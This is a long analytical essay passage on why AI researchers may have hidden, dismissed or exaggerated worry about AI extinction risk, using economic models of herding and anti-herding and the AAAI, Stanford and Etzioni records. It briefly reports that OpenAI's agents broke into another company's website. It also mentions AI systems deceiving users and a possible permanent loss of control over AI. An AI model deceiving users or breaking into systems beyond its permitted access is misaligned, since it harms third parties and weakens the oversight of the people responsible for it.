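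An expert who wants a good reputation will reveal strong evidence when finding it takes skill, but may hide it when others could attribute it to luck. Such an expert would publish a theorem that others can check, but might not mention feeling uneasy after seeing what the latest system can do, since a crank could feel the same way as easily as a good scientist. Reputational herding is therefore most likely where a worry rests on judgement, as most early worries about AI did.

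### A warning that will probably look wrong

In the examples so far, danger has been about as likely as safety. Most worried experts think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than that, which makes the incentive to keep quiet considerably stronger.

Suppose a field gives catastrophe a 5% chance, and half of its experts are able. Able experts are right 80% of the time, and the others are right half the time. A researcher who would be the first to warn gets a worrying signal. She doesn't know whether she is able, so she treats the signal as 65% reliable and now puts the chance of catastrophe at about 9%. If observers take what she says as honest, she can expect them to put the chance that she is able at about 32% if she warns and about 59% if she dismisses the risk.

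The first expert to speak has nobody to copy, but she still has a reason to hide a worrying signal. Since catastrophe is unlikely, able experts would see such a signal only 23% of the time, while the others would see one half the time. A worrying signal is therefore some evidence, even to her, that she isn't able. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the first expert in a field like this reports honestly only if the starting probability of catastrophe is between 35% and 65%. At 5%, she dismisses the risk whatever she has seen, so the rest of the field learns nothing from her dismissal.

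By Price's aviation standard, a 9% chance of catastrophe is a very good reason to raise the alarm. But observers who rate an expert by whether the catastrophe happens are asking which outcome is more likely, and at 9% that is plainly no catastrophe.

A worried expert might protect her reputation by stating a probability. A single outcome can't prove "I think there is a 9% chance" wrong, and observers could assess her over many forecasts. But this works only if they keep track of her probabilities. A journalist may report only that she fears extinction, and a colleague may remember her only as the one who thought AI would kill everybody.

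Extinction would also remove the reward for having been right. In the example, observers put the chance that the first warner is able at 62% if her warning proves correct, but no observers would survive extinction. Observers could judge her only if the catastrophe didn't happen, and they would then put the chance at 29%. If she cared only about her reputation, she would dismiss the risk even if she thought extinction was 90% likely.

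The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model care only about their reputations, but a researcher who thinks her children may die has reason to speak even if it badly damages her career. This is probably the weakest point in applying the model to people who were very worried. A researcher who warns bears all the harm to her own career and shares any benefit with eight billion people, so the model is more plausible for those who put the chance at 5%, especially if they doubt that one more warning will make a difference.

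Some catastrophes, including a permanent loss of control over AI, would leave people alive to credit those who gave warning. An expert who warns of catastrophe can also build a track record by predicting earlier, smaller developments, such as when AI systems will gain a particular ability or start deceiving their users. But if people heed her warning and prevent the disaster, she may look as mistaken as if there had never been any danger.

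The prediction's lack of a date also matters. Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters, argued for hours against a launch in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, and one said he was "appalled". The engineers' own managers, who had first agreed with them, gave way. The engineers had risked their standing with their employer and its client, but the shuttle exploded the next day, so they soon learned who was right.

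Nobody can settle an argument about AI extinction that quickly, because until a disaster happens, warners can say it is still coming and critics can say it never will. In the meantime, observers can judge experts only by whether they agree with each other. In the first example, where able experts all see the same signal, observers would put the chance that an expert is able at 60% if he agrees with a colleague and 33% if he doesn't. When a result was on its way, the second expert already expected roughly 60% from copying and 33% from honesty, so removing the result doesn't encourage him to be honest.

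### The reputation trap

In all these examples, observers judge an expert only after she gives an answer, but in some fields people lose standing merely for taking a question seriously. Price (2022) calls this a reputation trap in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*. Outsiders avoid the subject for fear of harming their reputations, and people who already work on it are considered disreputable, so others ignore their evidence.

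Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have found nuclear reactions at close to room temperature, and other laboratories failed to reproduce their results. Price argues that a failure to replicate can justify only a provisional rejection, and that later reports of success should have interested physicists. Most physicists ignored these reports. In one case he describes, two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for the effect, and a journal declined to send their paper for review.

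Cold fusion is an awkward example for showing that the trap keeps out good ideas, because editors also decline papers for being bad and most physicists still reject cold fusion. Price concedes that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. He argues that reputation is a tolerable filter when missing a good idea only causes delay. He mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed for their finding that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers before they won a Nobel Prize. A delay in recognizing a catastrophic risk could be fatal.

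An anecdote of Price's shows how hard it is to separate fear for one's own reputation from ordinary trust in other people's. In 2011, a physicist friend joked about two unlikely claims from Italy: a group said it had detected neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an engineer, Andrea Rossi, said he had a working cold-fusion reactor. The friend agreed with Price that the neutrinos would violate a more basic law of physics, but still thought them more likely because respectable scientists had reported them. The neutrino result was wrong because someone on the team had failed to tighten an optical lead. The friend was treating reputation as evidence, as experts in a cascade treat one another's dismissals, and had nothing to fear from saying what he thought about Rossi.

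In a reputation trap, the two motives reinforce each other. Some scientists avoid a subject because they fear for their reputations, and others infer from their absence that the subject has no merit. The trap also stops people from gathering evidence. A researcher who never looks into a disreputable risk has no private signal to hide, and can truthfully say in confidence that she isn't worried.

### Was AI risk a reputation trap?

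The philosopher Huw Price thinks AI risk had some features of a "reputation trap", a subject researchers avoid because working on it could damage their standing. In 2012 he was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. When he remarked to Rees that people regarded some of the centre's subjects as "a bit flakey", Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. They decided to use the reputations of Cambridge and the centre's distinguished supporters to offset this impression, so that serious people could find out which neglected risks deserved attention. At a workshop the centre held in 2017, researchers from fields including AI risk described the reputational trouble they felt they had met.

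The founders of such a centre have an obvious interest in believing that prejudice had held back the subjects it studies, and the workshop's participants were invited because they had felt this pressure. Their testimony shows that some researchers felt it, but it is little evidence of how common the pressure was or how many others it kept away.

The disapproval was public by 2023. That year, as Price recounts, *Nature*'s editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and contrasted them with serious discussion. They also questioned the motives behind such narratives, suggesting that talk of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. A scientist deciding whether to speak up could see that she might be accused of scaremongering and of serving industry.

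Yet the people the editorial criticised included some of the field's leading scientists, who had spoken anyway. Stuart Russell had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, an honour that scientists on the fringe rarely receive. A young researcher considering a warning that year had at least one eminent colleague to share the blame if it proved wrong, which in Scharfstein and Stein's model considerably reduces the damage to her reputation. A young researcher in 2011 had fewer such colleagues, so if concern for reputation kept anyone quiet, its effect should have been strongest in those earlier years.

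## The view that most researchers were not worried

Explanations based on information cascades and reputational herding both assume that experts were worried at some point. A simpler explanation is that most AI researchers were never worried. On this view, they thought the danger was remote or the idea of it confused, and said so, which leaves little silence to explain. Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* makes this claim plainly, counting most AI experts among the smart people who "aren't losing sleep" over a robot takeover.

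More public evidence supports this view than either of the others. From 2009 to 2019, prominent researchers repeatedly dismissed the danger under their own names and gave their reasons.

### The AAAI panel

As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel's task was to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

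AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became well-known critics of talk about killer AI. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering DNA.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. They pointed out that the biologists had faced a sudden new power, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The panel still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted technical work on how likely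 an intelligence explosion was.

The panel also suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This gave the chairs a reason to sound calm. But the panel discussed the subject at length and was open about its conclusions. The programme for IJCAI, a large AI conference, lists six members presenting the conclusions that July (*Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 2009).

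About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel's members had generally wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and the members had found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He then reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. People who are sincerely unworried behave this way, revising their opinion when they see new evidence and saying so. The change also means that by about 2014 the field was less united than its best-known spokesmen suggested.

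### The Roomba and Mars

By 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all expressed fear of AI. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) opened with the objection that none of them was an AI researcher.

Rodney Brooks, who had run MIT's AI laboratory and founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, was not worried. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he told people to relax because nobody would build a malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought that with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might produce AI with the intentions of a lizard.

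In early 2015, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. The interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, and noticed that Ng didn't answer directly. People still repeat the Mars comparison.

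A year later Ng, who had sat on a committee on the subject in 2009, repeated the comparison at a conference. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng told the audience he didn't object to such committees but didn't want to be on one.

### The Stanford report

The response to the AAAI panel led Horvitz to design the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project meant to assess AI and its effects every few years for a century. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covered eight areas of city life, such as transport and healthcare. The report's panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon.

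The AAAI panel in 2009 had doubted that people would lose control of AI at all, while the later Stanford panel said only that the threat wasn't imminent. The Stanford panel's 17 members were looking about 15 years ahead and focused on everyday applications.

Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee overseeing the project, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, later went further. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), they wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They explained that people see a machine drive a car and assume it could also learn to fold laundry, but the two tasks need very different methods. They also wrote that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. The panel's reassurance was the considered opinion of experts who had not set out to test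 the pessimists' case.

### The Etzioni poll

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had served on both panels, tried to measure opinion more widely. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions. The question gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a mind far cleverer than the best human brains at almost everything, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%.

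| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5% of the replies as supporting his view.

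In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked respondents whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, although he was one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI. Bostrom didn't claim that superintelligence was close either. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that he could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

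Their objection is sound, and it makes the poll weak evidence about worry. The 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" could have included any mix of people who were worried, like Russell, and people who were not, like Ng. Only the 20 who answered "never" had clearly ruled out the superintelligence Bostrom feared. Because the survey was anonymous, they had little reason to pretend, so the poll is good evidence that about a quarter of respondents sincerely rejected the premise.

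Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that did ask about outcomes. They reported that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That is also weak evidence. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people. "On balance bad" also covers outcomes far milder than extinction.

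Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, considered Etzioni's question too ambiguous to support many conclusions, since Fellows had to choose a date without being told how probable superintelligence had to be by then. In Walsh's own survey in early 2017, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person by 2061, and a 10% chance by 2035. Someone with those expectations could honestly choose "more than 25 years" and still see some chance of a drastic change within two decades.

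Etzioni's position was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, but not urgent. He and Russell therefore had similar views on when the problem might arrive, but disagreed about whether to start work on it now.

### Arguments about the danger

The dismissers argued both about whether the danger was real and about what fear of it would do to AI research. On the first question, Ng and Brooks mostly argued that the systems they were building offered no path to it. Ng observed that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so human-level AI would need quite different ideas. Brooks wrote that deep learning could label a cat without knowing what a cat is, and that it gave a machine no intentions; a Roomba, for example,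 doesn't know that people exist. He didn't expect faster computers to fill the gap, because people had flown winged aircraft for a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird.

These are good reasons to think that the systems of 2014 were harmless, but they don't establish that dangerous ones were centuries away. Brooks cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI in which experts did no better than anyone else, and he concluded that everyone was guessing. That would apply to his own prediction too. Selman looked at the same advances in perception and expected them to make decades of earlier work on planning and reasoning suddenly useful. He added that the success of neural networks had surprised the field, after many researchers had moved away from them.

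Another argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a will to dominate. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people associate intelligence with power because the two went together in primate evolution, though orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary. They added that natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive but didn't shape AI, which can therefore serve whatever goals people set for it. Two months later Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, likewise blamed talk of superhuman AI on flawed intuitions about intelligence. She was responding to Russell's *Human Compatible*, whose argument Bengio had understood without acting on it.

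LeCun and Zador give a good answer to the plot of *The Terminator*, but it hardly addresses Russell's worry. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the risk comes from giving objectives to something more intelligent than the people who specified them, when its behaviour is unpredictable and the results may be irreversible. The machine doesn't have to turn malevolent, because one that faithfully pursued a badly chosen goal would also be dangerous.

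LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and invent countermeasures along the way, including personal AI assistants that screen out manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* compares this reasoning with Yampolskiy's. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. These substantive disagreements count in favour of the sincere view, although what people argue in public may differ from how they reason in private.

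LeCun has not softened his criticism since. Business Insider reported that, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the fear of extinction "preposterous" and said current models were less intelligent than a cat. People were still making the argument about dominance in April 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* traced the fear to the idea of a machine that wants something and questioned whether a machine can want anything.

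### Arguments about priorities and the field

Many who dismissed the risk also argued that nearer harms deserve more attention. Ng worried about jobs, and LeCun and Zador about weapons, unemployment and inequality. Someone could accept this argument about priorities and still believe the long-term risk is real. Price replies that people can work on both, and that choices made now may limit what they can do later. He also thinks the possible loss is so large that those who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof, even if they are experts.

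Ng's Mars comparison is harder to answer in this way. If nobody knows what would reduce a danger, knowing that it is very large does not help researchers decide what to do. But the panel Ng had served on thought research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems was worthwhile. Selman later suggested provable limits on what a system can do, and separate AI modules that monitor a system while it runs.

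Fear for the field's funding and freedom is different because it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. AI research has been through "winters", periods when progress fell short of public expectations and funders withdrew. In 2017 Walsh cited them as a reason to lower expectations about the speed of progress. Grosz and Stone repeated the Stanford panel's warnings that misunderstandings could fuel opposition to useful technologies, and that poorly informed regulation would be "a tragic mistake".

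Researchers would have had reason to argue that panic could cut funding whether they were secretly worried or sincerely calm. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would see the loss of funding for a useful science as a real harm. These arguments therefore show what researchers stood to lose, but very little about what they believed.

### Did the dismissers mean it?

The best-known researchers who dismissed the worry very probably meant what they said. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, an expert has to say something, and a worried one copies his colleague. Real experts can stay quiet, and nobody obliged Brooks to publish an essay that called the worry "pure fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time". He and Ng also had their own evidence from building AI systems, so they don't seem to have been in an information cascade, although Ng did mention that most people he talked to agreed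 with him about machine consciousness.

The researchers who dismissed the risk also had interests at stake. Ng worked for Baidu and Brooks ran a robotics company, and Yampolskiy argues that people whose income and prestige depend on AI find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. Such interests usually affect what people believe, so they give us reason to doubt these researchers' judgement but hardly any reason to think they were hiding a fear.

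It is much less clear that they spoke for other researchers. The record comes from a fairly small circle. Five of the 17 people who wrote the Stanford report had been on the AAAI panel, as had Grosz, and Etzioni then ran the poll, so the two reports and the poll should not be counted as three independent judgements. Most researchers wrote nothing on the subject, and 113 of the Fellows Etzioni polled didn't reply.

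Sincere dismissal can also silence other people. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, an expert who contradicts a colleague looks less able, whether or not the colleague was sincere. A doctoral student worried about AI who read Brooks in 2014 would have learned that a founder of modern robotics thought her worry was a waste of time. She could have taken this as evidence that she was wrong, or as a sign that speaking up would hurt her reputation. Senior researchers may therefore have been sincerely unworried while their students stayed silent because of an information cascade or reputational herding.

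The tone of the debate made it even riskier to voice concern about AI. Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised for including the remark. Yampolskiy has collected terms critics have used for people who worry about AI, including "crazy", "alchemists" and "technopanic". Some of the critics he cites were not AI researchers, but a young scientist who voiced concern could still expect to hear such words.

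First-hand accounts of pressure are rarer than insults. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI came out, some senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. This is close to an account of researchers being warned off, but he doesn't name or quote the senior researchers, and their concern may have been sincere.

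Matthew Rahtz, a student in Zürich, described something vaguer. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017), he wrote that he had entered AI two years earlier "unequivocally excited" and now felt "a persistent sense of unease". The reputational model predicts that a researcher would hide such an ill-defined feeling, yet he published it in the AI newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. He attributed his unease to economists, philosophers and the mass media, and named no AI researcher among its sources.

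## The view that reputation rewards alarm

A warning about AI can damage a researcher's reputation, but it can also bring invitations, followers and grants that optimistic colleagues don't get. If the rewards usually outweigh the damage, researchers sound more worried in public than they are.

Economists have studied this incentive alongside reputational herding. In *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets* (2008), Hirshleifer and Teoh note that the desire for a good reputation may lead managers to act alike or to act differently from one another. Economists call it anti-herding when people exaggerate their differences from others because standing out is rewarded.

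### Why a crowded right answer is worth little

Economic forecasters compete for publicity. *Business Week* used to print an article, with a photograph, about the economist whose forecast for the past year was most accurate, while reporters had little reason to embarrass the least accurate one. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum 1999) models how such publicity affects forecasts.

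Suppose that 100 economists all think there is a 20% chance of a recession next year, and that a newspaper will divide $10,000 among those who turn out to be right. If 99 of them forecast no recession, each has an 80% chance of winning about $101, so that forecast is worth about $81. The one who forecasts a recession has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, so her forecast is worth $2,000. Others will join her until 20 economists forecast a recession and 80 don't, because either forecast is then worth $100.

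All 100 economists hold the same belief, but the profession looks divided to the public because 20 of them predict a recession that they privately think unlikely. When employers care only about publicity, the share of forecasters who predict each outcome matches its probability. When employers also pay for accuracy, forecasts move towards the middle, and when they pay only for accuracy, everyone makes the same forecast.

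If the members of a field all gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance and faced the same contest, five in every hundred would say it will happen and the other 95 would say it won't, so a few would overstate their fear and most would understate it. Like reputational herding, the example applies only to outcomes in which someone survives to award the prize.

Real forecasters also have private information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed that a winner-take-all contest leads them to rely on it too much. Suppose the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2%, and one economist has a private signal, as reliable as the consensus, that points to 4%. Her honest forecast is 3%. In a contest with many rivals who reason as she does, she will say about 3.2%. Going slightly above 3% hardly reduces her chance of being right, but it takes her further from the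 2% around which her rivals cluster, so she would share a win with fewer of them.

If the economist wanted clients to think her well informed, and they took her forecast at face value, she would say 2.5%. If she gave her honest forecast of 3%, they would infer that her signal had been 4%, which she expects to prove too high. She would rather they inferred a signal of 3%, the outcome she expects. She may therefore overstate or understate the same evidence, depending on how people judge her.

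Exaggeration harms public knowledge less than copying. Someone who understands the contest can work back from 3.2% to the 4% signal, whereas a researcher who repeats her colleagues' opinion whatever she has seen reveals nothing about her own evidence. By this reasoning, listeners should discount a warning from someone who gains by standing out, but not ignore it.

Researchers can be tempted to exaggerate even when they state a probability. Witkowski et al. (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that winner-take-all competitions can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely but wants to be remembered as the one who saw it coming might do better to say 50%.

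### Youngsters, old-timers and contrarians

In other models, people stand out to show their ability. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, described managers who want to look like fast learners. Able managers learn more from what they see, so their opinions change more. A new manager therefore exaggerates her own information to look able. Later in her career she resists new evidence, because changing course would suggest that she had been wrong before.

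Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and Anti-Herding*, considered two experts who speak in turn. If being the only able expert is worth much more than being one of two able experts, the second expert contradicts the first even when her own evidence agrees with his. In the model in Levy's *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004), decision-makers who know how able they are contradict good advice too often, and some don't ask for it even when it is free, because able people should need it less.

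The evidence on age mostly contradicts Prendergast and Stole. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which older economists strayed further from the consensus and older fund managers invested more boldly. But they add that Prendergast and Stole were describing someone who makes repeated public decisions about a question whose answer stays hidden and doesn't change. Whether advanced AI will escape human control fits that description better than how much the economy will grow next year. A professor who told reporters in 2015 that the danger was centuries away has a reason to resist evidence that it is closer, and someone who has predicted disaster for twenty years has a similar reason to resist reassuring evidence.

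### Do forecasters really exaggerate?

Laster and his colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for planning, to stay near the consensus. They expected independent forecasters, who need publicity to attract clients, to stray from it. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the corporations' forecasts.

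Standing out made forecasts less accurate. Of the 38 firms with long enough records, Laster and colleagues found only one that beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none in both. Still, the type of firm explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus, and Laster and colleagues admit that their evidence of strategic forecasting is indirect. Independent forecasters might stray because they trust their own judgement too much, which may also be why they work for themselves.

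Ottaviani and Sørensen found a similar pattern in research on stock analysts. Analysts' errors resemble one another partly because the same unforeseen events affect everyone's forecasts. Studies that allowed for this found that analysts exaggerated their private information in their earnings forecasts, which is the opposite of herding. So experts don't always herd, even in finance, the field for which economists developed the theory of reputational herding.

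### Prophets who turn out to be right

An audience that celebrates people for correctly predicting something unlikely will often celebrate poor forecasters. Suppose a crash happens one year in twenty. Ten forecasters out of a hundred predict a crash every year, while each of the other ninety predicts one in ten of the crashes that happen. When a crash happens, about 19 people will have predicted it, including the ten who predict one every year.

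*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) found that forecasters who correctly predicted extreme outcomes in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of interest rates and inflation tended to have worse overall records. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record of all. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to an interview with Denrell, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a Californian manufacturer told him it couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

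Denrell doesn't think these forecasters were seeking publicity. He chose the newspaper's survey because he thought its participants had no incentive to make optimistic predictions, and he attributes bold forecasts largely to personality, including a tolerance for risk and for disagreeing with others. Laster and colleagues regarded surveys of this kind as a source of publicity, so the two explanations conflict. If Denrell is right, the loudest warners may be stating their real beliefs but judging poorly, which would make their warnings weak evidence of danger.

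This is a reason not to trust someone's forecast of extinction merely because she was one of the few who foresaw the success of large language models. It applies less to researchers who give catastrophe a 5% chance and say so, because they aren't predicting that it will happen. A poor forecaster of inflation can also be right to point out a danger that others have ignored.

### Attention for people who are never proved right

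Laster and colleagues mention another possibility, the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the card index that journalists used to keep on their desks. A reporter who wants a range of views will call a well-known pessimist whether or not his predictions come true, so some forecasters may cultivate a reputation for permanent gloom or permanent optimism. Laster and colleagues didn't test this idea, but it fits forecasts of AI catastrophe better than a contest does, because a pessimist can get attention now and nobody can show that he is wrong.

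The hypothesis implies that the same people will take the same extreme position year after year. People who sincerely believe something and see no reason to change their minds also do this, so consistency alone isn't enough to tell whether someone is sincere.

### Do warnings sell AI?

Critics often accuse AI companies of using fear as advertising. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reported that people had often dismissed executives' dire predictions as attempts to promote their products' capabilities, present themselves as the best guardians of the technology, or encourage regulation that benefits the industry's leaders.

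Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in *A Misleading Open Letter about Sci-Fi AI Dangers Ignores the Real Risks* (2023), a response to a letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They thought the letter drew attention away from harms already happening and toward speculative dangers, and that it would help the companies it aimed to restrain.

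The companies do have a motive to raise alarm, since investors generally like to hear that a product is powerful. By September 2026, according to Ghaffary, Anthropic and OpenAI were close to selling shares to the public. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both continued to build AI while warning of its dangers. Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and Amodei has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

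The critics disagree about how the companies benefit from alarm. *Nature*'s editors thought alarm would weaken the case for regulation, while others think the largest companies want regulation because it will burden smaller rivals. Each may be right about some rules, since a company might welcome licences for advanced systems and oppose a law against discrimination by existing ones. But if critics count both supporting and opposing regulation as evidence of self-interest, it is hard to see what a company could do to prove them wrong.

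Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what it believes than its statements are. OpenAI said it had slowed parts of its development and paused some internal training because of safety concerns, which would be an odd way to promote a product. But this was the same summer that its agents broke into another company's website, so it may have been limiting the damage to its reputation. The pause shows that OpenAI took some risk seriously, though perhaps not the risk of extinction.

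Marketing also cannot explain the warnings of people who had nothing to sell. Yudkowsky's employer built no commercial AI systems, and Bengio already had his Turing Award when he began to speak about extinction. Nonprofits that study the danger depend on donors who believe in it, so their staff have an incentive too, but a different one from a company's.

### Employees who warn about their own companies

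Employees who contradict their own companies are harder to dismiss as salespeople. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher said he believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would eliminate all humans within a decade. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" just after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

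Several people working on safety had resigned from leading laboratories in the preceding months, and people give up more by resigning than by giving an interview. Those who stayed probably had something to lose too, because a slowdown in development would tend to reduce the value of any shares they held. These warnings are therefore better evidence of sincere fear than an executive's remarks are, although sincere people can be mistaken.

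Speaking out also had rewards. Jacob Coxon, a little-known Anthropic employee, explained his resignation in posts that received more than 100 million views. He could hardly have counted on that much attention, but the next employee who considers resigning publicly will know it is possible.

### Is the alarm itself a cascade?

Another sceptical argument is that the worried people are sincere but got their worry from one another. It is mainly about effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and rationalists, who gathered online around writing by Yudkowsky and others about how to reason well. The two communities overlap, and many members of both say that AI could cause human extinction. If most of them took their estimates from a few respected people, a thousand worried members might represent only a handful of independent judgements.

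Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made part of this case in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinising Classic AI Risk Arguments*. He said the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers people were committing because of them. He still thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

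The cascade model makes this suspicion reasonable, since in it a field can settle by mistake on worry as well as on calm. A newcomer to a worried community is in much the same position as the doctoral student among unworried professors, and may also lose standing if she presses her doubts.

But people in a cascade see one another's conclusions without the evidence behind them, whereas these communities publish their reasoning at length. A member who doubts an estimate can usually read the argument for it. Many members presumably don't, and rely on someone they trust. Shared arguments can also contain a shared mistake, so open discussion doesn't make members' judgements independent.

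The communities also attract people who are already worried. Agreement among members could therefore reflect who joins, and is weak evidence that they influence each other. Telling these explanations apart would require asking members what they believed before they joined, or checking whether the whole group's estimates shifted when one or two leading figures changed theirs.

Some of the concern also comes from outside these communities. Bengio changed his mind because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which everyone could examine. He could still be wrong about extinction, but he doesn't seem to have simply deferred to a few people's estimates.

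### When should each incentive win?

The reward for alarm depends largely on who is listening. Laster and colleagues assumed that regular users of forecasts check each forecaster's record closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. A researcher's colleagues and hiring committees resemble the regular users, and journalists and the public resemble the occasional ones. She may therefore have a reason to understate her worry in a job interview and exaggerate it on a podcast.

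When forecasts are soon tested, people who keep complete records can penalise exaggeration, but people who remember only the forecasts that came true will reward it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have not yet been tested, so colleagues will tend to judge a researcher by how closely she agrees with them, and the public will tend to judge her by how striking her claims are. This should make scientists more cautious among their peers and bolder in public.

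People inside a profession also have more to lose than people outside it. A machine-learning student in 2014 needed references from professors who mostly thought the danger was remote, whereas a writer or nonprofit founder could live on the support of the minority who disagreed. Public interest in AI has grown enormously since then, so the rewards of alarm have probably grown too. Those rewards are therefore a more plausible explanation for some of the warnings of 2026 than for what researchers said or didn't say ten years earlier.

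In anti-herding models, experts gain reputation by distancing themselves from the consensus in either direction. In a group where nearly everyone is frightened, the person who calls the fear absurd will stand out, and a reporter who wants a range of views needs a famous sceptic as much as a famous pessimist.

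## Do people set aside their own information? Laboratory experiments

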